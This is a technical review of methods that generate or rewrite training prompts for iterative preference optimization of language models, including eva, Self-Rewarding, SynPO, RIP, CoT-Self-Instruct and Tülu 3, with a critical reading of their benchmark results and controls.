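Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi^*$ is the best possible one. Regret is low on easy prompts, where the current policy already does well, and on impossible ones, where even the best possible policy would fail. A creator that selected prompts for low reward would tend to choose impossible ones.

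Nobody knows the best possible policy, so regret has to be estimated. Eva's estimate comes from several responses that the current policy writes to the same prompt. The best of them stands in for what the policy could achieve, and the worst for how badly it may do now. The estimate is the reward gap:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \max_i r(x, y_i) - \min_i r(x, y_i).$$

Suppose the policy answers each of three prompts six times and receives the invented rewards below. The last two columns give the chance of picking each prompt in a single draw. In the first of these columns, the chance is proportional to the gap, and in the second, it is proportional to one divided by the gap.

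| Prompt | Worst | Mean | Best | Gap | Chance by gap | Chance by inverse gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Peru | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 8% | 62% |
| Plan a week of meals for a diabetic vegetarian | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 75% | 7% |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 17% | 31% |

If the best possible policy would score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 on these prompts, the true regrets are 0.02, 0.30 and 0.05. Ranking the prompts by gap gives the same order as ranking them by true regret.

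But the gap measures how inconsistent the policy is, which can differ from how far it falls short. Suppose the policy made the same mistake in every meal plan and always scored between 0.50 and 0.52. The regret would be about 0.39, the highest of the three, but the gap would be only 0.02, so eva would rarely choose the prompt. Sampling more responses would help only if some of them avoided the mistake.

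The gap is more directly relevant to DPO. At the theoretical optimum, the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss equals the gap. The loss would therefore fall from 0.693 to 0.493 on the meal-planning pair, but only to 0.668 on the Peru pair. Ye and colleagues conjecture that training on high-contrast prompts first makes learning more efficient and improves generalization.

DPO, though, uses only which response won, not by how much. Any benefit may have a simpler explanation, which is that large gaps give more reliable labels. A reward model whose error on each response had a standard deviation of 0.05 would misrank two responses that truly differed by 0.05 about 24% of the time, and two that differed by 0.45 almost never.

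### A round of eva

The main experiment began with ordinary DPO on 10,000 prompts, about a sixth of UltraFeedback, a public collection of mostly human-written prompts. The eva round came next.

1. The policy wrote six responses to each of the 10,000 prompts, and ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored them.
2. The team drew a quarter of the prompts, about 2,500, giving each a weight in proportion to its reward gap.
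3. A language model rewrote each of these four times, in depth or in breadth, which makes about 10,000 rewritten prompts.
4. The team mixed rewritten and original prompts in a ratio of 80 to 20, for another 10,000 in total.
5. The policy trained with DPO on the best and worst of six new responses to each prompt in the mixture.

The original prompts in step 4 are a random sample of the old set, called a buffer, that keeps the training data from moving too far from that set. For online training, where the policy learns from its own responses as it produces them, Ye and colleagues suggest rewriting prompts in each batch instead of once per round. A buffer could then supply some old prompts to each batch.

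This creator is not trained, unlike those in later systems, which are trained by reinforcement learning. It also selects prompts only before rewriting them. An earlier method for training game-playing agents, which Ye and colleagues cite as a model, edited high-regret environments, tested the agent in the edited versions and kept only those where regret was still high. Eva does not test its rewrites this way, so a rewrite can be much easier or harder than the original, or even unanswerable, and still produce a training pair.

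### What the second-round comparisons isolate

All the second rounds below start from the same policy, after one round of DPO.

| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard win rate, % | Gain over round one |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | – |
| Old prompts, sampled by reward gap | 55.3 | 3.7 |
| Rewritten prompts, selection inverted | 52.3 | 0.7 |
| Rewritten prompts, chosen uniformly | 57.5 | 5.9 |
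| Rewritten prompts, selected by reward gap (eva) | 60.1 | 8.5 |
| New human prompts, unselected | 59.8 | 8.2 |

The rise from 51.6% to 55.3% came from training again on old prompts, without any new ones. It reflects both the second round and the selection of more informative prompts, so it doesn't measure either effect alone. Even so, it shows that the policy could still learn from the old prompts. Selecting the prompts with the largest gaps, instead of using the gaps as sampling weights, gave 56.1%.

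Ye and colleagues credit rewriting for eva's 4.8-point lead over a second round on old prompts, but some of that lead may come from extra training. The old-prompt version trained only on the selected subset, by default a quarter of the prompts. With otherwise identical settings, eva would have had four times as many pairs and training steps. The fair comparison would be a second round on all 10,000 old prompts, with new responses. If that round reached 57%, rewriting without selection would add almost nothing.

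The effect of **selection** is easier to isolate. The policies at 57.5% and 60.1% both trained on rewritten prompts but differed in how the team chose which prompts to rewrite. Choosing by reward gap added 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test requests. If GPT-4's verdict differed between the two policies on three requests in ten, the paired formula used for PFPO gives a standard error of about 2.4 points. The team also lists only one random seed, so this difference alone would be weak evidence.

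Two variants of the gap both reached 60.0%. One subtracts the average reward from the best, which is closer to the definition of regret, and the other subtracts the second-best reward from the best. Favouring prompts with a high average reward gave 58.5%, and favouring those with a low average gave 56.7%. The three gap measures probably choose many of the same prompts, so their results aren't independent, but their agreement makes it less likely that a lucky training run explains the result.

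Weighting prompts by the variance of their rewards, however, gave 54.8%, worse than choosing them at random. Yet variance and the gap measure nearly the same thing, since the standard deviation of any six numbers lies between 0.29 and 0.5 times their gap. Ye and colleagues report only a weak correlation between the two and argue that the gap better reflects room for improvement. Because variance is a squared quantity, it favours prompts with widely spread rewards more strongly, which may have made the sample less varied. The results of these two similar rules differed by 5.3 points, twice the apparent benefit of selecting by gap, so they must be sensitive either to small details of the sampling or to chance.

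**Inverting the selection** means rewriting mostly prompts where the policy's responses scored about the same. This round gained only 0.7 points, even though its prompts were as new as eva's, so new wording alone is evidently not enough. However, the inverted rule isn't the exact opposite of the original, because dividing by a score gap close to zero gives a prompt enormous weight. The policy may have trained largely on variants of prompts with nearly identical responses, which make poor preference pairs.

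### New human prompts with four training methods

The row for new human prompts is especially relevant to the question of stale prompts because these prompts came from an unused part of UltraFeedback and should have been about as difficult for the original model as the first 10,000. They raised the score to 59.8% with no selection or rewriting. Eva scored 0.3 points higher, a difference of one or two test requests.

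The team repeated this comparison with three other training methods. SPPO, like DPO, compares the policy with a reference model, while SimPO and ORPO don't need one.

| Arena-Hard win rate, % | Round 1 | Round 2, eva | Round 2, new human prompts | Eva's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 0.3 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 1.2 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 | 6.1 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 | 3.1 |

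Eva outperformed new human prompts with every training method, by an average of 2.7 points. New human prompts added 8.2 points with DPO but only 2.0 to 2.4 with the other methods, while eva added 3.2 to 8.5. The benefit of new prompts therefore depends on the training method, and generalizing from DPO alone would be risky.

These runs also don't show that rewritten prompts are better than human ones. The human prompts were sampled without selection, while eva rewrote selected prompts. With DPO, selection added 2.6 points among rewritten prompts, about as much as eva's average advantage. A run with new human prompts chosen by reward gap would show whether rewriting adds anything beyond selection, but none of the four comparisons includes one. Still, eva has the practical advantage of needing no further human prompts.

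Rewriting in depth makes prompts harder by design, so eva changes both the novelty and the difficulty of prompts, while new human prompts mainly change novelty. For DPO, eva's prompts and new human prompts gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the extra difficulty added little, unless some other effect of rewriting, such as unclear wording, cancelled its benefit.

### Later rounds

Ye and colleagues continued for more rounds with different numbers of prompts. These runs used DPO with an extra loss term that raises the likelihood of chosen responses and penalizes length.

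| Prompts per round | Prompts after round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | New human | 51.6 | 59.8 | 61.2 | – |
| 10,000 | Eva | 51.6 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| 20,000 | New human | 53.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | – |
| 20,000 | Eva | 53.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| 60,000 | Eva | 58.9 | 59.6 | 61.9 | – |

With 10,000 prompts per round, eva's gains were 8.5 points, then 1.9, then 0.2. This looks much like the pattern with a fixed prompt set, even though the prompts changed every round. The paper calls the improvement persistent, and the score did rise each round, but the last gain amounts to a single test request.

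The 60,000-prompt run suggests why the first eva round looked impressive. After one round on the full UltraFeedback set, the policy scored 58.9%, and a round of eva then added only 0.7 points. The policy that scored 51.6% had trained on a sixth of the available prompts and was far from a plateau, so it still had easy gains to make. The headline result therefore shows that rewritten prompts are good training data for a policy that is still improving, but it provides little evidence about whether they can restart one that has stalled. The 60,000-prompt run is a closer test of that, and its second eva round added 2.3 points, about one standard error.

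The 20,000-prompt runs seem to favour eva most, but its lead of almost 15 points over new human prompts is poor evidence until someone repeats the human-prompt run. That run's score fell by 6.2 points in round two, on prompts not used in round one, whereas smaller batches from the same collection raised the score by 8.2 points. A single round on all 60,000 prompts also worked well. Neither stale prompts nor a lack of human prompts can explain the fall. In a footnote on their round-by-round curves, Ye and colleagues suggest loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn as training continues, but that wouldn't explain why the run with 10,000 prompts per round kept improving.

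A further experiment removed the extra round by training the original Gemma model on the original and rewritten prompts together. The model reached 59.8%, almost the same as when it was trained on them in sequence. One round on 20,000 human prompts, a set of similar size, reached 53.2%. This is perhaps the best evidence that the rewritten prompts themselves helped, but it is weakened because the round-one policy's responses had determined which prompts to rewrite, and because the 53.2% comes from the same series as the odd declines.

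The paper also plots eva against training longer on the fixed prompt set and against adding new prompts without checking how informative they are. Eva stays ahead of both. The fixed-set curve is the closest substitute for the missing comparison, a second round on all the old prompts. But "training longer" could mean generating new responses to the old prompts or making more passes over the old responses, and these had very different effects in earlier experiments.

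By the end, the successful runs had all reached between 61.2% and 62.2%, whether they used new human prompts or eva and whatever the size of the round. Something other than the supply of prompts may therefore have set the limit. Ye and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the shrinking gains:

- Each round trains on responses that the policy wrote before the round began, and these become less representative as the policy changes.
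- Continued training may reduce the policy's ability to learn.
- Harder prompts may exceed what the solver can answer well.
- The reward model may judge responses to unfamiliar prompts less accurately.

They briefly tested a remedy for the third problem, in which the policy rewrote the best response to each prompt to make it more helpful and better reasoned, at a similar length. Adding this step to the first eva round raised the score from 60.1% to 61.9%. This gain is as large as that from another full round with newly rewritten prompts, though it is again less than one standard error.

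### Longer responses, different subjects and a fixed judge

Results on AlpacaEval 2 were much weaker. eva's first round raised the length-controlled win rate from 55.01% to 55.35%, while new human prompts raised it to 55.74%. Without length control, eva raised the win rate from 51.68% to 55.53%. GPT-4 Turbo therefore chose the new responses more often, but correcting for length removed almost all of the gain.

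The Arena-Hard win rate isn't corrected for length here, and the average response to that test became 13% longer, which may have raised the score. Length can't explain the whole gain, because the third-round policy trained on new human prompts wrote longer responses than eva's fourth-round policy and scored a point lower. But without a length-controlled Arena-Hard score, we can't tell how much of the 8.5 points reflects better answers.

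On MT-Bench, which scores 80 two-part conversations out of 10, eva raised the average from 8.66 to 8.90, while new human prompts left it about the same, at 8.64. Most of eva's gain came in the second part of the conversations, where its score rose from 8.32 to 8.75. The team suspects that rewritten prompts resemble follow-up requests, since both add demands to an earlier question. If so, eva helped by training a particular skill, and any prompts that trained it might have worked as well.

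A similar concern applies to subject matter. UltraFeedback covers some subjects much more than others, and the category with the lowest average reward also had the largest reward gap, so selecting prompts by gap changes the mix of subjects. Over successive rounds, eva moved the training prompts towards maths and coding, and Arena-Hard is also weighted towards these subjects. A policy trained more on the kinds of request in the test should do better on it, even if it could still have learned plenty from the old prompts in those subjects.

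The shift doesn't seem to have improved maths in general, because scores on GSM8K stayed flat, though its grade-school problems may be too easy to show an improvement in a model like Gemma. To separate the effect of subject from the effect of novelty, an experimenter could draw old prompts and new human prompts in the same proportions of maths, coding and other subjects as eva's final mixture.

ArmoRM stayed fixed from round to round, and its scores determined both which prompts to rewrite and which responses to prefer. Using the same scores for both makes its mistakes more damaging. If it gives one response an undeserved high score, the gap between scores widens, the prompt becomes more likely to be rewritten into four variants, and the same mistake may recur on each of them. Freezing the reward model avoids the feedback in DICE, where the judge changed along with the policy, but the policy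 can still learn the reward model's quirks.

Eva gained more on AlpacaEval 2 with better reward models, both among those that score single responses and among those that compare pairs. A better reward model might therefore raise the limit that new prompts alone did not. But it improves both the choice of prompts and the labels, and this experiment doesn't show which matters more.

### Which model rewrote the prompts

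The paper calls eva a form of self-improvement, which would be misleading if a much stronger model wrote the new prompts. Its appendix lists Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and Gemma-2-9B itself as default choices for the rewriting model, but doesn't specify which one was used for the 60.1% result. Gemini 1.5 Pro was far more capable than Gemma, and GPT-4o mini was probably more capable too.

A stronger rewriter could pass on some knowledge, but much less than in *WizardLM*, where the student trained on the rewriter's answers. In eva the policy writes every response, and the DPO loss doesn't train it to predict the prompt. But the rewriter can choose the subject and put hints in the question. For example, the fourth version of the transaction-manager prompt includes an instruction to start with "service discovery, load balancing, and fault tolerance". Even if the policy would not have raised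 these topics itself, its best response, which DPO reinforces, will probably discuss them. After training, it may still leave them out when a user's prompt doesn't mention them.

The human-prompt results limit how much a strong rewriter could matter for DPO, because no model rewrote those prompts and they produced nearly the same gain. It could matter more with SimPO, where eva beat human prompts by 6.1 points. But *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* argues that small models rewrite prompts better than large ones, in which case Gemma may have been a good rewriter for itself.

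Running eva once with each of the three rewriters on the same selected prompts would settle the point. Other researchers can approximate this experiment because the rewriting templates come from a public software package and the paper gives the main training settings. Ye and colleagues said they hoped to release their code, prompts and trained models, subject to approval.

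## Prompts written from scratch by a language model: Self-Rewarding, SynPO and CoT-Self-Instruct

Rewritten prompts often stay close to the originals. A language model can instead write prompts from scratch, starting from a few examples or keywords. This makes the supply practically unlimited, so the policy could get new prompts in every round. But nobody has checked whether these prompts are clear, varied and answerable.

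Two of the three methods below trained in several rounds, but neither team ran a version that reused the same prompts in every round. Their results therefore can't directly show that new prompts postpone a plateau. Where the results allow a comparison, the source of the prompts usually mattered less than other choices, such as how the team made the responses.

### Self-Rewarding: new prompts and a changing judge

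In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model judge its own responses. They first trained it to imitate 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses, then ran two rounds of DPO.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes a method in which the model also writes its own prompts. In the main experiment, however, a separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote a pool of prompts in advance to save time. It generated each new prompt from eight examples, six written by humans and two by a model. The team discarded prompts that were too similar to existing ones, contained certain keywords or had an unsuitable length.

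The policy then generated four responses to each prompt and scored each response three times from 0 to 5. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, unless those averages were equal.

| | Starting model | After DPO round 1 | After DPO round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preference pairs | – | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, % | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
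| Agreement with human rankings, % | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Response length (start = 100) | 100 | 142 | 234 |

The gains of 5.4 and 5.1 points show no sign of a plateau, but the second round had 75% more pairs than the first, a better policy writing the responses and a better judge. Any of these could have kept the score rising without new prompts. Responses also more than doubled in length, and the win rates aren't corrected for this. Length probably doesn't explain all of the gains, because the researchers themselves increasingly preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts.

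Each round's labels come from the model as it stood at the start of that round, and between the two rounds its agreement with people rose only slightly, from 78.7% to 80.4%. But a judge can also affect how many pairs the prompts yield. When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples, the model gave most responses a 4, and the same number of prompts produced only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. Those models improved much less. Prompts can therefore yield few pairs because the judge gives most responses the same score, even if the prompts are still useful.

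Running the second round four ways would separate the two causes, with old or new prompts, each scored by the old or the updated judge, and the same number of preference pairs in every run. Having the policy write the prompts is also worth testing. Yuan and colleagues tried this with 30 sets of examples and got a novel prompt every time, although after DPO the model tended to go on to answer the prompt it had written. They didn't train on these prompts.

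The final model beat Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval leaderboard of January 2024, but later work soon passed it. Its successors mostly changed the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the rapid saturation of earlier self-rewarding methods to their neglect of judging skill. It adds a step in which the model evaluates its own judgements, and reports a rise from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

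The original Self-Rewarding method improved maths little. Yuan and colleagues suspected this was because their example prompts included few reasoning tasks. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by having the model judge individual steps of a solution. If Yuan and colleagues were right, prompts on other subjects would have helped, but more prompts generated from the same examples would not.

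### SynPO: prompts from three keywords

In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write prompts instead of showing it examples. Their method, SynPO, starts with 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts and GPT-4 Turbo's responses to them. A copy of the initial model learns to reconstruct each prompt from three keywords. Two come from the prompt and one from an unrelated prompt, so the model learns to ignore words that don't fit.

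SynPO creates each new prompt by giving its prompt generator three words from a random paragraph of web text. Given "hive", "winter" and "sugar" from a paragraph on beekeeping, for example, the generator might write a question about how to feed bees in cold weather. The web text adds subjects that a handful of example prompts would not.

Each of the four rounds went as follows.

1. The generator wrote about 50,000 prompts, and the current policy answered them.
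2. A second copy of the initial model, the response improver, rewrote the answers. For this, the team had trained it to turn the policy's answers to the 18,000 original prompts into GPT-4 Turbo's answers.
3. The rewritten answer became the chosen response, and the initial model's answer to the same prompt became the rejected one.
4. A reward model removed pairs whose scores were too close. The team added 10,000 of the remaining pairs to those from earlier rounds.
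5. The initial model trained on the whole collection with SimPO.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last two rows show other methods that Dong and colleagues ran themselves, also with generated prompts.

| Win rate, % | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynPO, Mistral 7B | 6.6 | 13.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
| SynPO, Llama 3 8B | 5.4 | 10.6 | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
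| Self-Rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 5.4 | 20.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 24.8 |
| Best and worst of five samples, Llama 3 8B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 14.2 |

On Arena-Hard, both SynPO models peaked in round three and then lost about a point, which is within the noise of a 500-request test.

The Llama models finished almost 18 points apart even though all three methods used generated prompts. The difference must come mainly from the responses and how the methods ranked them. The method in the last row is closest to ordinary iterative preference optimization, and it produced the smallest improvement.

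SynPO also relied on a stronger model. Training Llama to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's 18,000 responses, with no new prompts or preference training, brought it to 20.1%. The response improver also passes on GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge, though indirectly, so "self-boosting" overstates how much the policy improved on its own.

Unusually, each round also restarts from the initial model with a larger training set, which grows from 10,000 pairs to 20,000, 30,000 and then 40,000. The rising scores may partly come from the additional data. In a separate test, a single round with 20,000 generated prompts scored 24.3%, slightly more than the 23.4% that the main experiment reached with 20,000 pairs after two rounds.

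That separate test compared sources of prompts directly. The team trained Llama for one round on 20,000 prompts from each source, generating the responses in two ways. Self-Instruct is a 2022 method in which a language model is given some example prompts and writes a new one.

| Length-controlled win rate, % (raw win rate in brackets) | SynPO responses | Best and worst of five samples |
|---|---|---|
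| UltraFeedback prompts | 23.8 (25.6) | 7.8 (6.2) |
| Self-Instruct prompts | 21.7 (21.4) | 9.1 (4.6) |
| SynPO prompts | 24.3 (24.5) | 9.2 (5.3) |
| SynPO and UltraFeedback prompts mixed | 23.4 (29.4) | 14.2 (6.9) |

Dong and colleagues conclude that their prompts are better than UltraFeedback's. With SynPO responses, their prompts lead by half a point, or four of the test's 805 prompts, and UltraFeedback's lead without length control. Changing the source of the prompts moved the length-controlled score by at most 2.6 points with these responses, while changing how the team made the responses moved it by 9 to 16. With the other responses, the prompt mixture did stand out, with a length-controlled score of 14.2%, though its raw win rate rose much less. Variety may therefore help when the responses are poor.

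None of these runs kept the prompts fixed while generating new responses. The closest was a second pass over preference pairs built from the 18,000 original prompts, which lowered the score from 24.6% to 22.4%. That pass reused the old responses as well as the old prompts, as did the extra epochs in earlier experiments. A proper control would keep the first round's prompts and add 10,000 pairs per round from the updated response improver.

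### RIP: judging a prompt by its responses

If a model can write any number of prompts, training can use only the best of them, provided someone can tell which those are. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, proposed judging a prompt by the responses it draws. Their filter, whose full name is Rejecting Instruction Preferences, looks at each prompt's preference pair and keeps the prompt if

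- the rejected response has a high enough reward;
- the rejected response is long enough;
- the reward gap is small enough.

The reasoning is that unclear prompts produce poor and inconsistent responses. Suppose a user writes "Make it better" and attaches nothing. One response may ask for the missing text, while another invents an essay and improves that. The reward gap between them is large, but the policy learns little about writing from it.

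Eva did the opposite of RIP and favoured prompts with a large reward gap. Each rule could be right for a different kind of collection. Eva's prompts came from UltraFeedback, which draws on existing instruction sets, while RIP's came from WildChat, a record of real chatbot conversations that includes nonsense and messages without a clear question. A large gap in a clean collection may mean that the policy sometimes fails at a reasonable task, whereas in a messy one it may mean that the task is unclear. No published experiment appears to compare the two rules on the same prompts.

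On WildChat, the filter raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to 57.8%, 9.4 points above the score from training on unfiltered prompts. It also raised the score by 8.7 points on Arena-Hard and by 9.9 points on WildBench, another test with difficult user requests.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues also generated new prompts with Self-RIP, in which the model sees eight prompts that passed the filter and writes a similar one, which is then filtered too. Training on these prompts instead of filtered human ones raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 57.8% to 60.2%, but lowered Arena-Hard from 43.1% to 42.1% and WildBench from 45.6 to 42.5. Overall, the synthetic prompts were roughly as good as the filtered human ones.

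Other teams have had less success with the filter. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a RIP-style filter on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, lowered average benchmark scores by 1.08 points for a Llama model and 0.67 for a Qwen model. Filtering by the coherence of the preferences instead raised the scores by 0.72 and 0.37 points. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, tested RIP on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 8.63% with the filter and 11.90% with all the prompts.

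Discarding prompts does more harm when most of them are good, which may be why the filter helped on WildChat and hurt elsewhere. But Yu, Yuan and colleagues also report gains on HelpSteer2, an earlier and fairly clean set, so this can't be the full explanation. The thresholds may also transfer badly between datasets and reward models.

Lee and colleagues had better results when they repaired weak prompts. If either of two responses to a prompt had a low reward, GPT-4o identified faults in the prompt, such as missing information, and rewrote it. This raised the same AlpacaEval score from 11.90% to 18.78%. Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task.

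The team explains this through the DPO loss. Let $u = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ be the margin by which the policy favours the chosen response. The pair's gradient is multiplied by $\sigma(-u)$, which is 0.5 at the start of a round, 0.12 when $u = 2$ and 0.02 when $u = 4$. If an unclear prompt produces a very poor rejected response, $u$ grows quickly and the pair soon has almost no further effect. A clearer prompt produces a better rejected response, so the pair keeps affecting training for longer.

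This argument also supports RIP's preference for good rejected responses. But if even the worst response to a prompt is excellent, the policy may have already mastered that prompt. In later rounds, RIP could therefore favour the prompts from which the policy has least to learn, unless the experimenter adjusts the thresholds.

Lee and colleagues also tried repairs during iterative training, with one rewriting step in each round. Training ran for three rounds both with and without repairs, so extra rounds can't explain a difference. With a reward model as judge, repairs raised the length-controlled score from 19.92% to 20.62%, left the MT-Bench win rate unchanged, and lowered the win rate on an Evol-Instruct test from 47.0% to 44.3%. With the policy's implicit reward as judge, repairs raised the MT-Bench win rate by 2.5 points and the Evol-Instruct win rate by 5.3 points. The benefit of clearer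 prompts after three rounds seems smaller than in single-round training, and it depends on the judge.

### CoT-Self-Instruct: planning before writing

In *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before writing each prompt. To write an open-ended request, the model receives two example prompts from the same subject category, lists what they have in common, plans a new prompt of a similar kind and then writes it. Drawing both examples from one category avoids unnatural mixtures, such as a storytelling request combined with a coding task.

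The examples were 4,000 WildChat prompts that had passed the RIP filter. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 5,000 prompts from each source and averaged its scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each with two GPT-4 models as judges.

| Average score | Without filter | With RIP filter |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, human prompts (WildChat) | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| DPO, Self-Instruct prompts | 47.4 | 49.1 |
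| DPO, CoT-Self-Instruct prompts | 53.9 | 54.7 |
| Online DPO, human prompts | 63.1 | – |
| Online DPO, CoT-Self-Instruct prompts | – | 67.1 |

In online DPO, where the responses stay up to date, the synthetic prompts scored 4.0 points higher than the human prompts, but only the synthetic prompts had been filtered. In ordinary DPO, filtering raised the human-prompt score by 3.9 points. If filtering the human prompts helped as much online, the lead would almost disappear.

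The ordinary DPO results are better evidence for the synthetic prompts, which led the human prompts by 7.1 points when neither set was filtered and by 4.0 when both were. But switching to online DPO made the largest difference in the table, raising the score with human prompts from 46.8 to 63.1. Newer responses may therefore be worth trying before newer prompts when a policy has stalled.

Reasoning helped only with the full template. A template that asked the model to think briefly before writing scored 46.6, slightly below the 47.4 for no reasoning. The full template also tells the model what to analyse and requires a plan, so the instructions may matter as much as the amount of reasoning.

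Filtering these prompts with RIP raised the overall score by just 0.8 points. The filter raised AlpacaEval scores and lowered Arena-Hard scores with both judges, so it could have lowered the overall score under a different choice of tests.

For maths and science problems, the model writes each problem together with its answer. A filter called Answer-Consistency then has a model solve the problem several times and discards the problem if the most common answer differs from the written one. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues tested this with GRPO, not DPO, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on the 2,926 problems that passed the filter, instead of all 5,000, raised the average score on four tests from 53.0% to 57.2%. With 893 problems in each set, filtering still raised the average from 50.9% to 54.2%.

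The same number of carefully selected existing questions, with answers from the stronger model DeepSeek R1, gave 44.6%. But the model that wrote most of the synthetic problems and answers was also more capable than the one being trained. When the model being trained supplied the answers itself, before training, the synthetic problems gave averages of only about 42% to 45%. Here too, much of the benefit seems to come from the answers to the new problems.

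### Duplicates, coverage, unanswerable prompts and test overlap

A generator can produce thousands of prompts that add little variety. The checks that the three teams report are uneven.

| | Self-Rewarding | SynPO | CoT-Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | Filtered by wording | Average similarity measured | No check reported |
| Topic coverage | Plotted against the example prompts | 1,000 prompts sorted by topic | Examples grouped by category |
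| Unanswerable prompts | Keyword and length filters only | Not measured | Filtered indirectly |
| Overlap with test sets | No check reported | No check reported | No check reported |

Self-Rewarding filters out near-duplicate prompts using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Self-RIP also uses ROUGE-L and rejects a prompt that scores 0.7 or more against an existing one. "Write a poem about autumn leaves" and "Compose a verse on fallen foliage" share one word in six and score 0.17, so the filter would keep both. "Explain the causes of World War I" and the same request about World War II score 0.86, so it would reject one of them, although they need different answers.

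Dong and colleagues compared meanings instead. They took 1,000 prompts from each of several collections, turned each prompt into a numerical representation and averaged its similarity to all the others. SynPO's prompts were less alike than those from UltraFeedback or Self-Instruct. But a duplicate barely changes this average. If a prompt's average similarity to 999 others is 0.1, replacing one of them with an exact copy raises the average only to 0.101. The share of prompts with a close match would be more informative, especially for matches between rounds, since a generator that repeats earlier prompts is no longer supplying new ones. None of the three papers reports this share. Loss of variety is a greater danger when the model that writes the prompts is itself trained with rewards, as in later self-play systems.

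Prompts written from examples tend to cover the same subjects as the examples, which may be why Self-Rewarding improved so little at maths. Filters can narrow coverage further. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues noticed that a single RIP threshold changed the mix of topics, because reward models give typical responses higher scores in some subjects than in others. So they generated 32 prompts from each pair of examples and kept the one whose worst response scored highest. This preserves the mix, but it keeps one prompt from every group even if all 32 are poor.

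None of the three papers reports how many of its prompts a person found unanswerable. The filters estimate answerability from the model's behaviour, which can't distinguish a faulty problem from one that is too hard. Answer-Consistency rejects both kinds, but it passes a faulty problem when the model makes the same mistake each time. Some of the 2,074 problems it removed may have been valid and hard enough to teach a stalled policy something new.

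A model that has seen public test questions may reproduce them when asked for new prompts, and the seed prompts may already contain those questions. Yu, Yuan and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with AlpacaEval 2 from their validation set, which they used to decide when to stop training. They don't list a similar check among the steps for preparing their training prompts.

SynPO's seed data may overlap with one of its tests. Its seed prompts are a random sample of UltraFeedback, which includes questions from TruthfulQA, one of the six tests Dong and colleagues use to measure general ability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, accounts for 61% of the Llama model's total gain across the six tests and 82% of the Mistral model's. The final policies trained only on synthetic prompts, but both the prompt writer and the response improver had learned from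 the seed data. The gain may still be genuine, and rerunning SynPO without the TruthfulQA questions in its seed set would show how much of it remains.

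## More prompts or more responses per prompt: Tülu 3 and the size of a round

A language model can write as many prompts as an experimenter wants, so the limit is the compute needed to answer them, judge the answers and train. The experimenter can use that compute for more prompts or for more responses to each prompt. Iterative training also requires choosing a round size, which is the number of prompts used before the policy writes new responses.

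### New prompts and repeated prompts

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) compared new prompts with repeated ones in a single round of DPO. Tülu 3 is a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of these tests used the 8-billion-parameter version, based on Llama 3.1.

The team made all the preference pairs before training. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including helpfulness and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected response.

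In one experiment, the team enlarged the dataset by adding pairs with new prompts, and scores rose noticeably on several tests. In another, they made more pairs from the same prompts in UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. That allows six pairs per prompt, or up to about 384,000 in total. The team trained on 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. On average, the largest set did no better than the smallest, and scores fell slightly on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and DROP, a test of reading comprehension.

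Both experiments increased the number of pairs, so the gains from new prompts can't be due to extra pairs alone. But the second experiment added neither new prompts nor new responses. Suppose a prompt has four responses, ranked from best to worst as A, B, C and D. The six pairs are AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. A is the chosen response in only three of them, and the average rank of the chosen response is 1.67. If the chosen response in the smallest dataset was always the best one, as in the team's own method, the additional pairs lowered the quality of the chosen responses. B is also chosen in two pairs and rejected in one, so some of the training on it cancels out.

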